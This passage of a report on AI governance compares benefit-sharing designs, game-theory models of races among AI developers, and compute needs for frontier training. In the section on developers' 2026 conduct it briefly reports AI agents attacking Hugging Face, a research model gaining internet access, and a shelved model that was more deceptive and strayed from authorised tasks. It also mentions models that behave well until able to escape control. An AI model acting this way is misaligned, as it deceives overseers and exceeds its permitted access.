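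Belfield admits that critics may see the chip agreement as an unfair divide between countries that may possess a dangerous capability and countries that may not, the same complaint that India makes about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a country could earn the right to import chips by regulating AI properly, whereas no member of the nuclear treaty can join the five recognised nuclear powers by behaving well.

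### Shares for anyone who can afford them

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that relies on the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide would buy their shares. A company's host country would regulate it and could halt dangerous work, but would promise not to nationalise it or force out foreign investors. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. If there were only one, governments might help it stay ahead by restricting its competitors' access to chips. Having several companies would restrict the frontier much less.

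Investors' voting power would not necessarily be proportional to the money they put in. In one illustration, the company issues ordinary shares with one vote each, which everyone could buy, and shares with 1,000 votes each, which founders and other key parties would hold. If only 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes, their owners would control 91% of the votes.

Bostrom defends the model's fairness by comparing it with an American government project. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96. Open investment would therefore be somewhat less unequal, though both figures are close to the maximum. Equal shares for everyone on Earth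 would give a coefficient of 0, but Bostrom doubts that the powerful would ever agree to anything like that.

He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Unlike MacAskill's reserve, buying shares would require money up front. A country that could not afford its share of a UN fund would be very unlikely to become a major shareholder in the world's most valuable companies.

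### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December, starts from the needs of countries with few AI resources. It combines income redistribution, transfers of technology and skills, and measures against the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who both co-wrote the framework, had written earlier in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread.

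The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) offers practical suggestions. India could host models in many languages on its public supercomputers and give partner countries credits for computing time. Companies could pool their patents and license them on easier terms, as drug makers have done with some medicines. Researchers from developing countries would lead a review of how AI is helping and harming people there.

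These measures would build the ordinary capability that developing countries asked for in 2026, and almost none of them would create a frontier developer. Local control of data, skills and downloaded models would also make countries somewhat less dependent on foreign suppliers. The framework is compatible with any of the other designs because it concerns how people share and use AI more than who trains the most powerful systems.

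### Comparing the designs

The table sets out what each design would do on paper, assuming that everyone kept their promises.

| Design | Who builds frontier AI | Who decides | Who is paid | Claims it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies hired by one project | The United States on most matters, the founders together on major ones | Shareholders, with 10% of equity for countries in good standing | Benefits |
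| Chips for Peace | Companies that meet common safety standards | Member governments | Members that would otherwise gain little, especially in the global South | Benefits, and in part independence and an equal say |
| Belfield's chip agreement and partnership | A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies | The partners, with an international agency checking regulation | Mainly the partners, though certified countries may buy chips | Benefits and independence, both in part |
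| Open global investment | One or more companies | Voting shareholders and the host government | Shareholders, and governments that tax them | Benefits, for those who can invest |
| Oxford framework | Existing developers, with limits on dangerous capabilities | Countries that join each scheme | Countries with few AI resources | Benefits, and in part independence |

All five designs can give latecomers some of the benefits of AI, but none fully meets their claim to independence. This is partly unavoidable, because a restricted frontier works only if most countries lack frontier compute. MacAskill's treaty would make the supplier's power somewhat less arbitrary by requiring a two-thirds vote to remove a country's good standing. But a country that lost its good standing could not appeal to anyone outside the project. An independent court with the power to restore access would protect it better.

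The claim to an equal say is the easiest to meet without adding risk, because a vote does not enable a country to train a model. O'Keefe comes closest to meeting it, by letting recipients help write the agreement. MacAskill could add a rule that the project may not train or deploy a more dangerous kind of system unless a majority of the countries in the reserve also agree. If the reserve had 150 countries, 76 would have to agree. The United States would keep control of prices, contracts and everyday business, and six founders would still have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

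Like any veto, this rule would sometimes delay a useful system, and governments might sell their votes or use them to extract concessions on other matters. But it would address the latecomers' complaint that they never agreed to the risk. The founders might refuse the rule, but they would then have to explain why countries that gave up building frontier systems for safety should have no vote on whether those systems are safe enough.

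## Do races become more dangerous as developers are added?

The earlier calculation used the same 2% risk of causing a catastrophe for every frontier developer, but in a race that risk may change as developers join. If adding a fourth developer raised each one's risk to 3%, the total risk would nearly double, from 5.9% with three developers to 11.5%. If it made them all more careful and lowered each one's risk to 1.5%, the total would stay at 5.9%.

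Nobody can test this by adding frontier developers, so the evidence comes mainly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Several models imply that extra developers usually make a race more dangerous, but in one of them a race between two developers is the most dangerous. How much the developers want to win and how close they are to one another can matter more than how many there are.

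### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' systems are never used, so they do no harm.

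The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by skipping precautions. If *μ* is 4, teams' capabilities can differ by up to four points, so skipping precautions seldom decides the race, but it almost always does if *μ* is well below 1.

Teams also differ from gamblers because they care what happens when they lose. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

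Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. This is plausible because researchers may know their budget without knowing which methods will lead to powerful AI. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εes*/*μ*. But the cut also makes the team's AI less safe in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*.

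Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* is below *en*, and zero otherwise. These safety choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

With *μ* = *e* = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. These figures follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts, but the reason for the increase is plausible. A given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The expected harm to the team from that cut shrinks as rivals join, because a team in a crowded race will probably lose and so will seldom suffer from its own carelessness.

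### Teams that know their own strength

The result can change if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Capable teams expect to win and have less reason to cut corners. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses complete safety if *x* is at least *en* − *e* + 1, and otherwise a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With *e* = 0.5, the threshold for complete safety is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five.

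If *μ* = 1, every team is below the threshold, and a race among five teams is riskier than a race between two (72% against 56%). But if *μ* = 4, the five-team race is slightly safer (4.0% against 4.7%). Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this version, and that the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

Because the threshold is higher with five teams than with two, the winner cuts corners more often, in 24% of races rather than 14%. But it cuts them less severely, since the best of five teams is usually close to the threshold. When the winner does cut corners, the average risk of disaster is one in six with five teams and one in three with two. Across all races, the risk is therefore slightly lower with five teams, at about 4% compared with about 5% with two.

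This exception gives little support for having many developers. With the same *e* and *μ*, the risk is lowest, at about 3.1%, with three or four teams. It rises to 6.4% with six teams and 34% with ten.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team and *e* is enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, leaving less than a 20% chance that its AI would work. Losing is worth 0.2 to the runner-up, because the leader's AI has a 40% chance of working and the runner-up values that success at half its own. The runner-up therefore has nothing to gain by overtaking, but it would if the leader chose a safety level any higher than 0.4.

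The more teams there are, the closer the second-place team is likely to be to the leader. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), or a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. The table gives the risk of disaster for *e* = 0.5 in each case.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 4 | Five teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
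| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

Five teams are riskier than two in four of the six comparisons, but the importance of ability, *μ*, affects the risk even more. When teams know only their own capability, raising *μ* from 1 to 4 cuts the risk for five teams from 72% to 4%, far more than any change in the number of teams could. Governments can do little about *μ*, which depends mainly on the technology.

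### Rivals that are close together

In the model just described, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research also involves luck. They model a race between two states and use a number *m*, called decisiveness, to set how reliably better performance leads to victory. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]. If the first state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52.5% when *m* is 1 and 99.3% when *m* is 50.

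More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them. Albert Einstein, for example, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But states that discover they are nearly level cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, openness about capabilities makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive.

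Dividing compute more equally could therefore make a race more dangerous even if it added no developers. Suppose two developers in the model of Armstrong and colleagues have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capability. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If a transfer of compute cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A newcomer might hardly affect the leaders if it stayed far behind, but an equal share of compute might let it draw level with them.

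Sharing could also make the developers less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries build trust by sharing technologies or merging their projects. If sharing compute halved both the leader's advantage and the enmity, the ratio *Δ*/*e* would be unchanged and the leader would be as careful as before. If one side shared under pressure with a rival it still distrusted, the transfer would probably close the gap without reducing the enmity.

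### Making it less costly to lose

When teams don't know their capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so doubling the number of teams and halving their enmity leaves the risk the same. In the example with *μ* = *e* = 1, cutting the number of teams from five to two reduces the risk from 80% to 50%. Keeping all five teams but reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 eliminates the risk.

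One way to reduce enmity is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits they make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives a share *τ* of its profits to good causes. Developers may value those causes less than their own profits, and *d* measures how much less, from 0 if they value the donation as highly as money they keep to 1 if they see no value in it.

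The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If developers value the donation fully, pledging 80% of profits reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.2, enough to remove all risk in the example with five teams. If they value the donation half as much as their own profits, they have to pledge 89% for the same reduction. Pledging 89% is a large sacrifice, but it raises each team's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.47. The payoff is so low without the pledge because a team has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, only a one-in-five chance that its AI will work. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

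The same pledge is less effective when all the teams know each other's capabilities. With five teams, it would cut the risk from 83% to 39%, and only a promise to give away the entire windfall would guarantee safety. In the proposal, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no team has to make a sacrifice that its competitors avoid. The winner might still be powerful enough to break its promise.

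A treaty that shared AI income with latecomer countries might therefore make racing less dangerous as well as fairer, but only if the competitors care about the recipients. With *d* = 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever the pledge, and the race is as dangerous as before. A developer that doesn't care about the recipients gains less from winning but also proportionally less from a safe defeat, so it has no new reason to be cautious.

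The model also assumes the winner can divide the prize, which is reasonable for profits but less so for military power. If the American and Chinese governments are racing mainly because each fears what the other could do with superintelligence, sharing the profits would leave most of the enmity in place. An enforceable agreement on how the winner may use its AI would do more to reduce that enmity.

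### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the question of sharing limited compute. In its model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

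Splitting the same pool of resources among more firms leads each to devote a larger share to speed. Suppose that one firm with 100 units of resources spends 40 on speed and 60 on safety. If five firms have 20 units each, fear of the others might lead each to spend 15 on speed and 5 on safety. The industry would then spend 75 units on speed and only 25 on safety. AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

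A global cap on compute would not prevent this, because it would limit the total but still let firms choose how much of it to use for safety. Requiring every developer to use a certain share of its compute for safety would address the problem more directly, if inspectors could tell real safety work from work that is only labeled as safety.

The model also has a critical market size, above which a firm's expected value from building AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race beyond that point because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

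Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm and that a catastrophe would cost every firm 20. If AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, building it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the winner. If the chance is 50%, building it is worth −5, and a firm able to prevent AGI would do so. But a firm can usually stop only itself, and if its rivals continue, it still faces the 50% risk and gives up any chance of winning.

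*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning and argues that when every player suffers equally from a catastrophe, a larger catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. Each player expects the same loss whether or not it races, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. This conclusion is too pessimistic if a player's own caution changes the chance of disaster, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It is more realistic for a minor developer that expects others to build the same system a few months later.

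The effect of giving each firm more resources also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. More resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms can invest in both speed and precautions. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Sharing compute equally would instead produce many developers that each have little to spare.

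A cautious newcomer can still help. When one developer credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals have less to fear from it and should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome for this reason. A latecomer's public project might have this effect, but only if rivals could see that it was cautious and believed it would stay so. A government that had just spent billions of dollars to escape dependence on foreign AI might struggle to persuade them.

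### When two rivals are the worst case

A year earlier, one of the same economists, Polborn, had reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper starts from the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Beyond some unknown point, loosening the restrictions destroys everyone, so the risk depends entirely on the least careful developer. If no catastrophe happens, developers with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

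In this model, the least careful developer determines the risk, so a developer that is more careful than the others reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. All of them therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how loose those are.

When more developers compete, each has less reason to loosen its restrictions slightly, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. The main harm a developer would suffer in a catastrophe stays the same, since dying is just as bad for it however many others die too. A race between two developers is therefore more dangerous than a race among three or more, provided that the developer keenest to win fears a catastrophe at least as much as it values winning.

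Polborn gives a formula for the resulting risk. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and small advantages are very likely to decide the race, the formula gives a risk of 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. But the formula only rules out gains from loosening restrictions a little, and with five or ten developers, one of them would still gain by loosening them a lot. The paper's fuller condition also rules out gains from these larger changes, and gives a risk of 38% with five developers and 34% with ten. The risk is still highest with two developers, but adding more reduces it much less than the formula implies.

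Even that benefit depends on newcomers being no keener to win than the existing developers. If a third developer joined the two in this example and valued winning twice as much as they did, the risk would rise from 42% to about 56%. A latecomer that saw frontier AI as its only chance of national independence might well be the keenest competitor.

The models differ partly in what happens to the losers' systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless team endangers the world only if it wins, so a team with many rivals can expect its own carelessness to do no harm. In Polborn's model, every developer deploys its system, and any of these systems can cause the catastrophe. Today's market is more like Polborn's model, since several companies sell frontier AI systems at once. Armstrong and colleagues' model would better fit a race to build a superintelligence that could stop all later projects.

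Polborn also assumes that all developers face the same unknown danger point, as they would if they shared a flaw, so a newcomer adds no independent chance of error. If newcomers made their own mistakes, the added risk could easily outweigh a modest increase in caution. Restraint also takes nothing from a developer's budget in the 2025 model. In the 2026 model, speed and safety compete for the same resources, which fits AI better because both need compute and skilled staff.

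Having similar technology may encourage racing. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. The first to release wins more of the market. Releasing first helps most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe, because an unsafe system would have to be withdrawn anyway. The more alike the two systems are, the more likely it is that if one is safe, the other is too, and the stronger the temptation to release early. Similarity between developers, which was the main objection to the independent-error arithmetic, makes separate accidents less likely, but in this model it also gives developers a reason to test less.

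Competition can have the opposite effect in the same model. If private tests reveal little and the two systems are very similar, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release, which can delay useful products. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If the first firm's system had already escaped control, waiting would not have protected the second firm.

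### An experiment with pairs of players

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race online in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

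A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafely half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players in the 90% group did not choose safely more often than players in the 60% group. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they chose unsafely.

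The clearest pattern came from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one, the odds that a player would choose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of recklessness, the estimate was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

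The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely when both players had just chosen safely, but the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.113), and in a simpler analysis the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

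The experiment also did not test whether adding developers makes a race more dangerous, because every race had two players. If people do copy unsafe rivals, a larger race might be more dangerous because it is more likely to include an unsafe player. But players might pay less attention to each rival when there are many. In the experiment, a setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so they are a poor substitute for human executives.

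### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, although its rivals were close behind. In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

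OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

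These decisions count against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, in which no competitor ever delays for safety. They don't refute the models, because teams usually take some precautions even in a dangerous equilibrium. The pauses were also short, lasting two weeks or less each, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits, which the race models leave out.

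Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals carried on. Dziuda explains racing in almost the same terms. The argument gets stronger as developers join, because a company that hopes others will follow its restraint must persuade more of them.

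A company that would not pause alone might pause if its rival did too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose technology becomes dangerous once it advances beyond what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are slightly past that limit, but race if they are far past it. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if the firms reach it early. Faster safety research doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the firms may race even when safety advances almost as quickly as the technology.

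Governments could instead slow all the developers at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race at full speed and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. These figures are judgements, but they show how much someone might expect regulation to reduce the risk without changing the number of developers. Companies may even welcome such rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common limits can relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up.

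Some employees doubt that their companies will be careful enough without such limits. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Two resignations cannot show how much of the problem was due to competition, or whether either company would have taken more care with fewer rivals.

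Competition can also reward caution. Forethought points out that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers will often notice a model that lies to them or ignores their instructions, but they are much less likely to notice one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control. Competition therefore gives developers a stronger reason to fix everyday faults than to prevent a catastrophe.

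## Would equal shares create more frontier developers?

Dividing compute more equally adds frontier developers only if the new shares are large enough for frontier training. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, frontier training needs at least 20, and each frontier developer has an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. If one developer holds all 100 units, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If five developers hold 20 each, all five can train frontier models, and the risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If ten hold 10 each, none of them can train frontier models alone, and the risk from frontier training disappears. But if those ten pool their compute into two projects of 50 units each, the risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%.

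Dividing compute more equally can raise or lower the risk: going from one holder to five raises it, and going from five to ten lowers it. The risk is highest when as many holders as possible have just enough compute to develop a frontier model. Ten small holders are safe only if they don't pool their compute, since five pairs would bring the risk back to 22.6%. They would also miss out on any benefits a frontier model could bring them.

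### How risk grows with compute

The example assumes that a developer with 100 units is no more dangerous than one with 20. But extra compute lets a developer train a more capable system or run more copies of it, which probably raises its risk. If every 20 units instead added an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, a single developer with 100 units would have a 22.6% risk, the same as the combined risk from five developers with 20 each.

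The table compares this case with three others. In all of them, a developer with 20 units has a 5% risk.

| How one developer's risk grows above the minimum | One developer with 100 units | Two with 50 | Five with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.0% | 9.8% | 22.6% |
| With the square root of its compute | 10.8% | 15.0% | 22.6% |
| In proportion to its compute | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| With the square of its compute | 72.3% | 47.3% | 22.6% |

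If total compute is fixed and every developer's share is above the minimum, the effect of spreading compute depends on how a developer's risk rises with its compute. Spreading raises total risk if doubling a developer's compute less than doubles its risk, and lowers total risk if doubling the compute more than doubles the risk. If risk rises in proportion to compute, spreading makes no difference because only the total matters, as with carbon emissions.

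Nobody has measured this relationship. One hint comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), which estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart but may do research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers cannot split their work perfectly into parallel tasks. If danger were proportional to research speed, it would grow roughly as the square root of compute, since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. The second row of the table would then apply, and spreading compute would raise the risk.

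But danger may also rise sharply at some level of capability, such as when a system can do AI research without people. If only a developer with more than 50 units could reach that level, smaller shares would prevent that rise but allow more ordinary accidents.

### What frontier training takes in 2026

Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster of chips $5.7 billion. Such projections are rough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

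A developer must pay for experiments as well as the final training run, and the experiments use most of its research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. At those rates, a developer that trains a $1.1 billion model spends between $5 billion and $11 billion on research compute. A newcomer might need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

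We can compare developers' chip counts with what countries would hold under equal shares. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, to be the most powerful of 2026. It also estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The world total was then just over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

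| Holding | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Equal share for each of the 193 UN members | 89,000 |
| Leading data centre in mid-2024 | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.4 million |
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.5–2.3 million |
| India's share if the world divided compute per person | 3.0 million |
| Present holdings of all countries except the United States and China | 3.1 million |

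An equal share per country would be about a sixteenth of Colossus 2. With equal shares per person, if frontier training needed a Colossus 2, only India and China would have enough compute, and the United States would have about half of what it needed. If a tenth as much compute were enough, about twenty countries could train frontier models.

Even the smallest share in the table, 89,000 H100s, could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, running at 40% of the chips' top speed. The first model in Epoch AI's records to pass that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In eleven months the same chips would reach 10²⁷ operations, the level above which MacAskill's project would require permission.

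If countries divided all chips evenly, nobody could assemble another Colossus 2, and the best new models would be ones that all 193 countries could train. The relevant threshold for safety is therefore the compute needed to build a dangerous system, which may be much less than the compute needed to match today's leader.

### Pooling in one project

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together because none of them could keep up alone without spending at wartime levels. Their partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and would use public supercomputers and five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. It would try to recruit from abroad, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It would also bet on new methods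 that need less compute. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that members could share the fixed cost of training and still run the finished models on their own chips.

If the members decide together how safely to work, the partnership counts as one frontier developer, even if it trains several models. It could still lead to more developers, because members would regularly share research findings and the founders could license the finished models to members or publish the weights. A member that later left would also take trained staff and knowledge of the methods with it.

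Leicht (2026), a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a more expensive version in *The Moonshot*. Leicht wrote it in June 2026 after the American government used export controls to force the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, because of domestic worries about cybersecurity. Other countries lost access although the decision had nothing to do with them. Leicht still favoured managing dependence on American AI, but set out what the alternative would require.

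His project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Between $275 billion and $300 billion would go on about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies and other payments to keep the support of voters and industries. The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they depend on American security guarantees. The project would be run like a private company, with an official from each government as a go-between, and would absorb teams from existing firms such as Mistral and Cohere.

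This would also be a single frontier developer, and it would leave fewer small companies trying to become one. Under the earlier assumption of six developers with a 2% risk each, a seventh would raise aggregate risk from 11.4% to 13.2%. Three separate projects in Europe, Canada and Australia would raise it to 16.6%. But Leicht, like Abecassis and colleagues, thinks no country in the group could pay for a project alone. If so, pooling their shares would create a frontier developer that separate shares would not, as when the ten small holders combined.

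Leicht and Abecassis disagree about whether a cheaper attempt is worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues say that even a project that fell short would train experts and build useful infrastructure. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht thinks a project that stays a few months behind is nearly useless as protection. If the United States keeps selling access to its best models, countries can buy something better, and if it stops, the second-best model will not protect them. He also thinks a bet on new methods is unlikely to succeed, because a rival with more compute and talent would probably find them first.

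The costs support Leicht's view. At his prices, $5.7 billion would buy about 60,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 150,000 H100s, or about a tenth of Colossus 2. The five gigafactories together would have perhaps a sixth of the chips in his plan. Leicht says his numbers could be far off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

Leicht is also critical of his own plan and expects that "none of this will happen". The United States could refuse to sell the chips, or offer one member of the coalition a better deal to leave. If it refused to sell, Leicht proposes that the coalition withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and other supplies in return, which he calls a highly risky bet. To discourage members from leaving, he would have them commit most of their money in advance and forfeit it if they withdrew.

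For safety, his hiring plan deserves as much attention as the money. The project would recruit thousands of people, largely from the leading laboratories, partly for the techniques they would bring. That would spread frontier methods even if the project failed.

### Cheaper training and copied answers

Better training methods let a developer do more with the same chips. In the opening example, ten holders with 10 units each pose no risk because frontier training needs 20. If better methods halve that minimum, all ten become frontier developers without acquiring more chips, and aggregate risk rises from zero to 40.1%. A treaty that relied on small shares would have to keep reducing them as methods improved.

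Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this case and finds that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

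It is uncertain how much compute this saves, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that the saving is several-fold and probably less than ten-fold. Small models also lose much of the large model's knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. The largest of four models distilled from it scored 62.1%, and the smallest, about a twentieth the size of the largest, scored 33.8%. Developers still need to train a model by trial and error for it to reason well across many kinds of task.

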